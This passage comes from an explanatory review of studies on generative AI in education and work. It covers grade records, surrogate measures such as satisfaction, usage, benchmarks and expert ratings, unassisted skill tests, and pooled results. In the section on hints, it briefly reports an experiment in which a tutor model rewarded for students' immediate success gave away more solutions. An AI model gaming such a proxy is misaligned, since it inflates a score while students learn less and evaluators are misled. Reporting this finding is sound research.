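The mix of users also changes over time. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that, at one elite college, men were 22 percentage points more likely than women to have started using AI by autumn 2023, but 9 points by autumn 2024. Comparing users with non-users can therefore give different results in different years even if the effect of AI stays the same.

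By comparing courses, researchers can study AI's effect on grades without knowing which students use it. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, using records of 138,386 University of Michigan students. If students hand in AI work for marks, grades should rise more in courses that depend on take-home assignments than in courses with supervised exams. The researchers found no robust rise and could rule out an average increase of more than 0.11 on a four-point scale. They also summarize studies at universities in Israel and Texas that did find increases. The Israeli increase was between 0.6 and 1.3 points out of 100, much smaller than the 18 percent rise in Chinese homework scores.

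The pandemic makes these estimates less certain. Take-home assessment, and probably lenient grading, became more common in 2020 and 2021, and courses were still returning to normal when ChatGPT appeared. The Michigan result changes from no clear effect to a small increase depending on how long one assumes the pandemic affected grades. Instructors may also have kept grades down by assessing more work under supervision. Stable grades for take-home work don't show that students learned as much as before.

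### Agreement and disagreement with the trials

In the Chinese and ALEKS records, as in the Turkish trial, results were better when AI was available and worse when it was not. The records also fit the idea that Contractor and Reyes found gains partly because their study session had a fixed length. In China, where students could stop as soon as they finished their homework, the losses were concentrated among those who spent less time on it.

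Other results agree less well. In the short experiments, gains came mainly from reading tasks and losses from mathematics problems, but the Chinese students lost most in politics and geography. Their homework may have consisted of questions that a chatbot could answer outright. In China, younger students lost more than older ones (24 percent versus 17 percent), while on ALEKS the change in study time was much smaller in middle school than in high school. Chinese teachers told the researchers that older students did more of their work under supervision, which may not be true in America.

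The timing is easier to reconcile. The Turkish loss appeared within a single session, while the Chinese loss took about six months to develop. GPT Base already contained the problems, so students could copy from it at once, whereas the Chinese students had to learn how to use general chatbots for their homework. The change on ALEKS grew every quarter, while the estimated loss per user in China shrank. Both can be true because the ALEKS figures cover all students, and the share using AI was rising.

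The Chinese loss of 0.84 SD in mathematics is the hardest result to reconcile with the rest. The clearest losses in the trials were about 0.2 SD, and the ALEKS estimate corresponds to a fall from about 80 to 75 percent correct. The ALEKS figure includes students who never used AI, so the loss among users would be larger, and months of delegated homework should do more harm than one practice session. Even so, the Chinese estimates are probably too high, because the early dates are doubtful and the losses are large even in subjects where few students used AI. The trials give good reason to believe that copying homework reduces learning, but they don't support a loss this large.

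## What satisfaction, usage and benchmark scores fail to show

Most schools cannot wait for a randomized trial, or for 30 months of exam records, before choosing an AI tutor. They usually have only students' opinions, usage figures and the developer's benchmark scores. These are surrogate measures, collected because the outcome that matters, what students can later do without AI, is slow or expensive to measure. Several trials recorded surrogates alongside an unassisted test, so it is possible to check whether a school that relied on the surrogates would have chosen well.

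### When a surrogate is valid

Medical researchers have the same problem, because it can take years to find out whether a drug prevents deaths. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard for relying on a quicker measure: the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. If it does, then once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had adds nothing to their prediction:

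average outcome, given surrogate and treatment = average outcome, given surrogate alone

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, which is a much easier requirement to meet but isn't enough by itself. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for irregular heart rhythms. Patients with these rhythms were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug made the rhythms less common, so it won approval. Later trials found that it significantly increased deaths from heart disease.

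The same thing can happen with an AI tutor. Suppose a school has equal numbers of stronger and weaker students and gives a chatbot to a random half of each:

| | Average practice mark | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger students, no AI | 80 | 70 |
| Weaker students, no AI | 40 | 30 |
| Stronger students, chatbot | 95 | 65 |
| Weaker students, chatbot | 75 | 25 |

The chatbot raises the average practice mark from 60 to 85 but lowers the average exam mark from 50 to 45. Even so, students with higher practice marks do better on the exam, both with and without the chatbot. If every student scores exactly the average for their row, the correlation between practice and exam marks across the whole school is 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. A head teacher who saw only that correlation could reasonably take practice marks as a guide to learning.

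Prentice's condition fails here because a practice mark predicts a lower exam mark when the chatbot helped the student earn it. A student who gets 80 in practice without AI gets 70 on the exam, while one who gets 75 in practice with the chatbot gets only 25. Practice and exam marks correlate because stronger students do better at both. That correlation doesn't show how a tool that raises students' practice marks will affect their exam marks.

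Hardly any surrogate meets the condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Researchers also cannot confirm it just by checking the equation in one trial. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the surrogate and the outcome may have common causes. For example, a motivated student may both practise more carefully and revise more before the exam. A weaker requirement, which the trials can test, is that the surrogate correctly shows whether a tool improves or worsens the outcome.

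### What students believe they learned

Students in the Turkish trial overrated both tutors. Dolan's PsyPost article *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as their classmates but scored lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the textbook group but scored about the same. Both groups had just done well in practice, which may have misled them.

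At Middlebury, by contrast, students' ratings of their own knowledge did not reflect a gain in their test scores. Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. Access to AI raised test scores by 7.2 percentage points, but it changed the average rating after the session by −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. A week later, the ratings still did not clearly differ between students who had access to AI and those who did not.

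In both trials, students with a general chatbot rated their learning about the same as students without one, even though the chatbot lowered test scores in one trial and raised them in the other. A school relying on these ratings would have drawn the same conclusion from both.

Self-ratings respond to large changes. In the Middlebury comparison group, the average rating rose from 1.56 to 4.79 during the session, while the share of correct answers rose from 31 to 56 percent. Both fell over the following week. Students could evidently tell that they knew more than they had an hour earlier. To judge the chatbot, they would also have had to know how much they would have learned without it, which they could not observe.

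After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students who had not been allowed AI estimated that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, but the measured effect was 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed AI estimated that it had raised theirs by 3.0 points.

Access to AI was assigned at random, so it probably lowered the estimates, but this doesn't show that trying AI makes people good judges of it. The students with access also thought that AI had raised other students' scores by 11.2 points, almost three times the measured effect. Both groups misjudged their own results too, guessing that they had about 37 or 38 percent correct when the average was 51 percent. About 30 percent of the students with access never used AI, so for them an estimate of zero was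 correct. The close match between the estimate of 3.0 points and the measured effect of 3.9 may therefore be partly luck, especially as the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 8 points.

The students understood the main risk of using AI but could not accurately estimate how much it had affected them. In answers to an open question, 69 percent of those who mentioned any effect on learning mentioned both a benefit and a harm. Many said the result depends on how a student uses AI.

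### Satisfaction and engagement

The trial at 19 universities tested effects on satisfaction and engagement over whole terms. Li and colleagues measured satisfaction by each university's end-of-term course ratings. They measured engagement by whatever a class recorded, such as attendance, homework completion or time on the course website. The AI aids raised exam scores by 0.32 SD. The estimated effects on satisfaction (−0.11 SD) and engagement (−0.07 SD) were negative, but both could easily be due to chance.

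These results make it unlikely that satisfaction or engagement rose as much as exam scores did, though either could have changed somewhat. The plausible range is −0.31 to +0.10 SD for satisfaction and −0.35 to +0.20 SD for engagement. A dean who judged the aids by course ratings would have seen no reason to keep them.

The trial's student survey and its course ratings support opposite conclusions about the AI aids. In the survey, 16.1 students said the aids had improved the course for every one who said they had made it worse. About five students thought additional aids would improve the course for every one who thought they would make it worse.

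A course rating reflects the lecturer, the workload and the room as well as any AI aid, so a useful aid might barely change it. The survey was about the aids themselves, but it went only to classes that had them, so students had to compare the course with a version they had never taken. Only 2,019 of the 4,898 students invited replied, and those who disliked the aids may have been less likely to do so.

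The survey also contains a correlation like the one that misled the imaginary head teacher. Students who said the aids had improved the course rated the statement that they had learned a lot at 4.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 among those who said the aids had made it worse. This could mean that good aids lead to more learning, or equally that students who like a course rate everything about it highly.

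In other studies, satisfaction and learning did not always rise together. At Middlebury, 88 percent of students who used AI called it helpful, and access raised both test scores and enjoyment of the task, the latter by an estimated 11 percent, with some uncertainty. But *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of AI tutoring research by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), describes a tutor called Ruffle&Riley that increased engagement without a significant short-term learning advantage over reading.

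### Usage figures

A student cannot learn from a tutor they never open, so usage comes close to meeting a condition that *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls causal necessity. Under this condition, the treatment can affect the outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. When children spend two minutes a week on a reading platform, as in one of the American literacy trials, the usage figure alone is enough to conclude that the platform is unlikely to be teaching them much.

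High usage is much less informative, as the GRE tutoring study illustrates. Northcutt and colleagues counted the messages students sent and the practice problems they got right at the first attempt. In the mathematics sessions, ten more messages went with 0.52 more correct problems, and ten more correct problems went with a gain 5.6 percentage points larger on the test without AI. Even if both links were causal, ten extra messages would add very little through practice:

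0.52 × 5.6 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.3 percentage points

The AI tutors received between 13.5 and about 35 messages per session on average, a difference that would be worth about 0.6 points by this calculation. Message counts are therefore a poor guide to which tutor teaches best. Across the 12 tutors tested in both sections of the exam, the rank correlation between average messages and average gain was only 0.20. GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model that took 31 seconds to reply, had the fewest messages and the second-highest gain. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had more than twice as many messages and the lowest gain.

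Correct practice is a more promising measure because it records something the student did. But students could ask the tutor for help before they answered, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the tutor's own answer key. The link between correct practice and gains was also weaker in the Verbal section, where chance could explain it.

### What tutoring benchmarks score

Benchmarks test tutoring without students taking part. In a typical one, a model receives a problem and a student's mistaken work, or part of a conversation, and writes the tutor's next reply. People or another language model then score the reply. The simplest criterion is correctness, and others are whether the reply identifies the mistake, locates it and gives the student something to do next without revealing the answer. According to Northcutt and colleagues, TutorBench uses expert-written conversations with invented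 students, and a language model marks each reply against a checklist made for that conversation.

Correctness and teaching need separate scores because a model can solve a problem well and still explain it badly. Adak and colleagues report that scores for the two abilities do not rise together on MathTutorBench, another benchmark. They also warn that language models used as judges don't match human judgments on every quality. Some developers test tutors on simulated students. If a simulated student understands hints more readily than a real one, a tutor tested on it will look better than it is.

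Other tests rely on expert preference. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared human and AI tutors in text without knowing which was which, and chose the better one on a set of criteria. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared different tutors' replies to the same student mistakes. Expert human tutors scored above average and novices below it. The better models came close to the experts, while a weaker one, Phi-3, scored more like the novices. The scores reassuringly separate experts from novices, but they measure the quality of the replies, not what a student would learn from them.

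Most tutoring scores come without evidence that a higher score leads to more learning. Of 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 76 had at least some evidence about the quality of the teaching. Ten measured human learning, and only one met their strict criterion for testing transfer or delayed retention. These figures are not failure rates, because many of the other studies never set out to show that students learn.

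### Expert ratings and learning gains

The GRE study provides the most direct check, because Northcutt and colleagues collected both expert ratings and learning gains for largely the same models. Fifty-one experienced GRE tutors made 2,028 comparisons between pairs of AI-written lesson plans, including their practice problems. Both plans in a pair were for the same student, and the experts did not know which models had written them. The researchers converted these choices into a score for each model:

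chance that an expert prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

The chance is 50 percent when two models have equal scores and about 73 percent when one leads by a point. The scores clearly separated most pairs of models. Anthropic's models did well, particularly the Opus series.

The learning gains do not show that some models tutored better than others. Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points, but if all 12 tutors had been equally effective, differences at least this large would have arisen about three times in four. The standard deviation of the 12 averages is 1.3 points, and chance alone could have produced nearly all of it, because the standard error of each average is roughly 1.2 points.

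The study shows that differences between plans that were clear to experts had too little effect on an hour's learning for a trial of this size to detect. A school that paid more for the model with the best plans would have had no evidence of better results. The experts may still have been right about which plans were better, because the order of the gains is mostly noise and no rating could have matched it closely.

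Northcutt and colleagues also scored the tutoring conversations using six fixed rules that checked, for example, whether the tutor asked the student to explain something or invited an early attempt at a problem. Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score, 89 out of 100, but ranked tenth of the 12 tutors for learning gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69 and ranked third. The rank correlation between conversation scores and learning gains, calculated from the published figures, is −0.01.

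The expert human tutors had the lowest conversation score, 61, yet their students gained 14.9 points, more than students with most of the AI tutors. The humans scored low partly because they spoke on video calls while the AI tutors typed. One scoring rule requires a tutor's turn of at least 140 words, which is long for speech. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated the rules as predictors of learning.

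The researchers suspect that fast replies partly explain why models with low teaching scores still taught as well as humans, because students who wait less write more. The comparison between tutors offers little support for this explanation, since the rank correlation between reply time and learning gain was also about −0.01.

### Hints and later exams

Many tutoring benchmarks reward a model for holding back the answer. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the amount of help students received predicted their later exam scores. It used records from an American university course in which 203 students could consult GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, during programming assignments. A classifier rated 14,637 replies from 0 (no real help) to 4 (a complete solution). More than half were complete solutions, and another 40 percent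 were detailed explanations.

The students then took three exams without AI. Earlier marks and the kinds of messages students had sent explained between 12 and 30 percent of the variation in scores. Adding the average level of help explained only one or two percentage points more, which could be due to chance. More help was associated with slightly higher scores on two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

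This is weak evidence that hints make no difference. Almost no replies were hints, so we can't tell from the records what would have happened if most had been. The classifier also often mislabeled complete solutions as explanations, which would make any difference between the two harder to detect. And students who received more help may have differed from the others in ways that their earlier marks did not capture.

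Randomized comparisons are better evidence, but they have mixed results on whether a benchmark that rewards hints would predict learning. Such a benchmark would have ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, and in the Turkish trial, students who had used GPT Tutor did score higher on the exam than those who had used GPT Base. It would also have ranked the guarded tutor Iris above ChatGPT, but in the Munich trial, students learned about the same amount with either.

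A score can also become less reliable once developers train a model to raise it. Adak and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated students in which rewarding a tutor for students' immediate success made it give away more solutions. Giving away solutions can raise immediate success, the surrogate, without improving learning, which Prentice's condition rules out.

### Which surrogates have earned some trust

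The table compares each surrogate with the result on an unassisted test.

| Measure | Trial | Result on the measure | Result on the unassisted test | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score with AI | Turkey, GPT Base | Higher | Lower | No, opposite |
| Practice score with AI | Turkey, GPT Tutor | Much higher | No clear change | No |
| Belief about own learning | Turkey, GPT Base | No difference noticed | Lower | No |
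| Belief about own performance | Turkey, GPT Tutor | Better | No clear change | No |
| Self-rated knowledge | Middlebury | No clear change | Higher | No |
| Predicted gain, students without AI | Middlebury | +25.5 points | +3.9 points | Yes, but far too large |
| Estimated gain, students with AI | Middlebury | +3.0 points | +3.9 points | Yes |
| Course ratings | 19 universities | No clear change | Higher | No |
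| Recorded engagement | 19 universities | No clear change | Higher | No |
| Survey about the AI aids | 19 universities | Very favourable | Higher | Yes, but no comparison group |
| Expert ratings of lesson plans | GRE study | Clear differences between models | No detectable differences | Not established |
| Messages per session | GRE study | Large differences between tutors | No detectable differences | Not established |

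Developers still need surrogate measures because trials are expensive and slow. In the GRE analysis, payments to participants alone came to more than $120,000, at $50 per session. By the time the results came out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models. A company that changes its tutor's instructions every week can't run a trial for each version, but it can run a benchmark overnight.

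Surrogates are most useful for rejecting bad tutors. Bastani and colleagues found GPT Base's high error rate by asking it for the answers to the practice problems, which anyone could have done before students used it. Expert review can catch errors too. In the GRE study, students tended to dispute fewer mathematics answers from the models whose practice problems the experts preferred (rank correlation 0.71 between the expert score and a low dispute rate). This agreement suggests that the experts were noticing real faults, although students may dispute correct answers.

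Correctness and usage are therefore reasonable minimum requirements, since a tutor that is often wrong or that nobody opens is a poor choice whatever its other scores. Passing both checks is much weaker evidence in a tutor's favor, because the fraction experiments found a loss with an AI that had every correct solution and that most participants used.

A short test taken without AI right after the session is a better surrogate than any in the table because the tool can't contribute to the score. But it can miss a benefit that appears only later, as may have happened in Kazemitabaar's Python course.

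## The same test applied to workers and teachers

Employers usually judge an AI tool by assisted performance, meaning the work people do with it, and most research on AI at work has measured the same thing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) cite studies in which customer-support agents resolved 15 percent more issues with an assistant and programmers finished a task 55.5 percent faster. The least experienced people usually gained the most. Because they are also still learning their trade, Shen and Tamkin ended their own experiment with an unassisted test.

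### Programmers learning a new library

The 52 participants were mostly freelance or professional programmers. All wrote Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote code to retrieve records and handle any that were missing.

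Everyone had written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio, without AI help.

The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz and the comparison group about 66 percent, a gap of 4.15 quiz points, or 0.74 SD. With 26 people in each group, chance typically shifts such a gap by about 0.28 SD, so the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The trial therefore provides fairly strong evidence of a loss but only a rough estimate of its size.

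This loss became known as 17 percent, the same number as in the Turkish trial, but the two figures mean different things. The Turkish figure is a share of the textbook group's score. Shen and Tamkin's is a share of the whole quiz, and 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percent. Calculated the Turkish way, the programmers' loss is larger:

(66 − 50) ÷ 66 ≈ 24 percent

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Those four would have needed more time than the limit allowed, so the comparison may understate the time saved.

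Some people saved no time because they spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The nine who pasted in its code were the fastest. Another nine retyped its code by hand, which took about as long as the comparison group needed for the whole task. They did no better on the quiz than those who pasted, so typing out a solution evidently taught them little.

The groups differed most on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they resolved errors on their own. This is plausible, but the study did not randomize how many errors people ran into.

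Participants without AI also reported having learned more, so participants' opinions matched the test results, unlike in the Turkish trial. But they gave those opinions after the quiz, which had just shown them how much they knew.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| What they did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
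|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI, and the 12 in the top three averaged 33 percent. People chose their own pattern, so the table doesn't show that adopting one of the bottom three would let someone use AI without losing anything. The comparisons of students who chose how to use a chatbot have the same weakness. The highest average also comes from only two people.

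The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, argues that the experiment can't show whether AI impairs learning, because the two groups had such unequal tools. Participants worked on a job-interview website that apparently lacked the automatic code completion of an ordinary editor. The AI assistant could fill in those details, while the comparison group had to work without that help and under more stress.

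This limits what the experiment shows, since programmers with a normal editor might have fared differently. But worse tools and more stress would probably have lowered the comparison group's quiz scores, and that group scored higher. Shen and Tamkin had also noticed the problem in a pilot, where people without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax, so they added syntax hints before the main experiment.

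Two of the blogger's other objections are stronger. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat $150, which encourages copying. An employee who will need the library next month has more reason to learn it. Shen and Tamkin also gave the quiz right after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted.

One strength of the experiment is that it checked that the comparison group followed the rule against using AI. In two earlier pilots, 35 and 25 percent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. Without such checks, an online study might have AI users in both groups.

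### Senior and junior patent lawyers

One hour with a new library is a short time to judge a professional skill. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues followed patent lawyers for three months in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026). *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part and 91 completed the program. Under the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), about two-thirds of participants were to receive a specialized AI tool, with training, for both the test tasks and their daily work.

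Independent attorneys scored the test drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts by lawyers with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90 days.

On day 90, all the lawyers also reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI, a task called redlining. A Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the results. Senior lawyers who had worked with AI did 0.45 SD better than those who had not. Junior lawyers, with less than seven years' experience, showed no average gain, even though AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors'.

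In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor warns that "Young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence". The warning may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 juniors did the redlining, and just seven of them were in the comparison group. Chance alone would typically separate groups of 17 and seven by:

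√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45 SD

This is as large as the seniors' whole gain. The juniors may have gained as much as the seniors, or nothing, or lost ground.

The seniors' gain is only slightly better supported. If the other 67 lawyers who finished were split two to one between AI and no AI, the difference between their groups would typically vary by about 0.26 SD through chance alone, before any adjustment for earlier scores. Almost a third of the original lawyers had dropped out by then. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and six of the seven researchers work there.

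### Adults with less schooling and customer-support agents

In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) randomly gave an AI assistant to some adults in a group with varied schooling, then set everyone a follow-up exercise without it. On the first task, better-educated participants outperformed less-educated ones by 0.548 SD without AI. With AI, the gap was 0.139 SD, about three-quarters smaller. Better-educated participants were clearly ahead again on the follow-up exercise.

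The commentary *Will AI Democratize Skills* reports that adults without postsecondary education still kept some of their gains from using the assistant, and it reports no evidence of harm to either group.

People who used the assistant heavily did well on the first task however little effort they made. On the follow-up, Cruces and colleagues found substantially better results only among heavy users who had also worked hard at the first task. The study did not randomize effort, so harder-working people may simply have done better on both tasks.

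Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used system outages to measure how workers performed without assistance. *Generative AI at work* covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company and more than three million chats. An assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. During outages, agents who had been working with the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they began using it.

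Agents couldn't prepare for an outage and were serving real customers, which makes this a more natural test than a quiz. But the company introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random, and faster chats aren't always better. Contractor and Reyes cautiously describe the result as consistent with learning.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, studied 573 management consultants, some of whom got ChatGPT and training in using it for data science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on all three tasks than those without it. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did not do detectably better than the other consultants.

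The gain came from a trial of about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota. One group used AI from the start and the other only for final editing, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the early users did better later, even without AI, which surprised the researchers.

| People | Result with AI | Unassisted measure | Result without AI |
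|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | No clear time saving | Quiz straight afterwards | −0.74 SD |
| Patent lawyers | Drafts better by 0.34 to 0.38 SD | Correcting a draft on day 90 | Seniors +0.45 SD; juniors no average gain |
| Adults of mixed schooling | Education gap three-quarters smaller | Follow-up exercise | Some gain for the less educated |
| Customer-support agents | 15 percent more issues resolved | Chats during outages | Faster than before they had AI |
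| Consultants | Higher scores on three tasks | Technical questions | No detectable gain |

Prior knowledge may explain some of these differences. Senior lawyers and support agents were using AI for work they already did, so they could compare its suggestions with what they knew, while the programmers and consultants were attempting something new. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that adults with less schooling gained more lasting benefit than those with more. The studies also used different measures. A quiz can reveal missing concepts that would never slow a customer chat, and a person can get faster at chats by remembering a few good phrases.

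### When the AI helps one person and another should benefit

A teacher's skill matters mainly because of what students learn, so testing the teacher without AI would answer only part of the question. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth therefore gave AI to teachers and measured the effect on their students. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. According to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, it covered 14 Turkish schools and the tool ran on GPT-4o. Teachers in the AI group mostly used it to write lecture notes, exercises and exams.

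Their students' motivation fell by 0.11 SD, and the students rated their classes as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Average achievement did not change, but both achievement and confidence fell among students of lower-performing teachers. Outside examiners ran the tests, so stricter marking by those teachers can't explain the drop in achievement.

FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that Sungu suspects stronger teachers treat AI material as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyze the material, so this is a guess. They also identified lower-performing teachers by their students' earlier marks, which depend on the students as well as the teacher, so the result may reflect weaker classes rather than weaker teachers. Teachers in the comparison group could use any other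 AI tool, so the trial measures the effect of providing this particular tool, not the effect of teaching with AI.

Sungu and colleagues describe a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts for another but has interests of their own. A teacher who generates a worksheet in a minute saves time, but the students are the ones affected if it is dull. The teachers did not reliably notice any harm to students. On average, they did not change their minds about whether AI helps students learn, although the heaviest prior users became more pessimistic and the lightest became more optimistic.

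The better-known trial of Tutor CoPilot had a more positive result. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied 900 tutors who taught 1,800 American schoolchildren in online chats. They gave some of the tutors an AI program that suggested what to write next, such as a hint or a guiding question. The children never used the AI themselves, but those whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was 9 points for children with lower-rated tutors.

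In this trial, both the tutors who got help and the children they taught benefited. Tutors with the program asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, which one would expect to help the children. In Turkey, teachers got ready-made material, but nothing in the results suggests that they taught better with it.

The effect on weaker teachers also went in opposite directions. One possible reason is that Tutor CoPilot gave advice when an inexperienced tutor would otherwise have given away the answer, while the Turkish tool did part of the teacher's preparation. This is only a hypothesis, because the trials also differ in country, class size and subject, among other things. Neither result shows whether the teachers or tutors would later have taught better or worse without the AI.

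### Unassisted skill or performance with the tool

The children in the Tutor CoPilot trial lost nothing if their tutor needed the tool to think of a good question, and a client who receives a sound patent loses nothing if the person who drafted it needed help. If the tool is always there, performance with it is the outcome that matters, and an unassisted test measures something the worker will never have to do. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a worn frame that lets a person lift heavier loads without making that person stronger.

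Learning to work without assistance also takes time, and some skills stop being worth that time. Shen and Tamkin accept this. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because an AI query or a web search easily fixes syntax errors. The blogger jenniferplusplus goes further and argues that AI now produces so much code that only extensive automated testing can catch its faults, but still considers it critical to understand how the system works.

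The strongest reason to care about unassisted skill is that somebody has to check the AI. Shen and Tamkin chose debugging, code reading and concepts for their quiz because programmers need all three to supervise code they didn't write. How much this matters depends on the tool:

errors that get through = drafts × AI's error rate × (1 − share the reviewer catches)

Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 5 percent of 1,000 drafts. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors misses 10, and one who catches 30 percent misses 35. If a better AI makes serious errors in only 1 percent of drafts, the reviewers miss 2 and 7, so the skilled reviewer catches 5 more errors than the other instead of 25 more. If the firm then produces five times as many drafts, the difference is 25 again. Better AI therefore makes a skilled reviewer less valuable per draft, but not necessarily less valuable to the firm.

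These studies don't show that people must learn without AI to be able to check its work. The redlining task, in which lawyers had to find faults in someone else's draft, came closest to testing that skill, and the senior lawyers who had worked with AI for three months did better on it. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results suggest that learning with AI may weaken the skill in people who are new to a subject, but a quiz about a software library tests less directly whether someone would notice a fault in real code.

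Workers also lose access to their tools sometimes, as the support agents did. For most office work, a short outage is a nuisance that hardly justifies years of practice. The case for practice is much stronger for someone who must act at once or answer questions in a courtroom or client meeting with no time to consult an assistant.

Fan distinguishes between people who use AI to apply a skill they already have and people who are still learning one. The same person can be in either group depending on the task, since an experienced programmer is a beginner again with an unfamiliar library. Records of AI use mostly cover what skilled workers produce, so they provide little evidence about whether beginners are becoming skilled.

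The quality of the draft is a reasonable measure of success when an experienced lawyer drafts a routine patent. It isn't enough for a trainee whom the firm expects to review other people's drafts in ten years, because the firm is also paying for the trainee's later judgment.

A firm may still decide not to pay for training. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, and that firms are hiring fewer juniors because AI now does the routine work that used to train them. A firm can save money by hiring experienced people from its competitors instead of training its own. If every firm does this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire, even though each firm's figures for work done with AI will have looked good throughout.

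## Pooled results and the design of the next trial

Employers deciding how to train junior staff and schools choosing a tutor will seldom find a trial of their own tool with their own people. They usually rely instead on a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomized studies of students and found that access to AI raised scores on unassisted tests by 0.19 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many other meta-analyses report averages at least twice as large, partly because they count different things.

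### Fourteen studies and seven rules

Contractor and Reyes included a study only if it met seven rules. It had to assign AI at random, measure the outcome with an unassisted test, and report an effect in standard deviations, or figures that convert to one, with a margin of error. The comparison group had to have no AI and no strong replacement for it, such as a human tutor or structured hints. The study needed at least 50 participants, and they had to be students, not working professionals or people recruited online.

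The unassisted-test rule excludes practice scores, such as the ones GPT Tutor more than doubled in Turkey. The comparator rule excludes the large gain in the Harvard physics lesson because the comparison group had active learning. The rule about students excludes two of the clearest losses, among programmers and adults solving fractions. No rule requires equal study time, so the pool includes the Nigerian program, which gave its students about 13 extra hours of English.

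Several of the other studies are small and medical. Dental students in Wuhan trained for a week with instructional videos, and those who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 SD higher on a virtual-reality skills test. Dental students in Cyprus did an assignment with either ChatGPT or an ordinary literature search, and the ChatGPT group scored 0.52 SD higher on a surprise exam. Medical interns in Guangzhou learned no more from two weeks of ChatGPT-assisted teaching than from standard bedside teaching (−0.07 SD), though nearly everyone scored high on the exam.

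The seven studies with fewer than 200 participants have an average effect of about 0.35 SD, and the seven larger ones about 0.10 SD. Kraft found the same pattern across education research. A likely reason is that small studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished, though the small studies here may also have tested better uses of AI.

### How the average is formed

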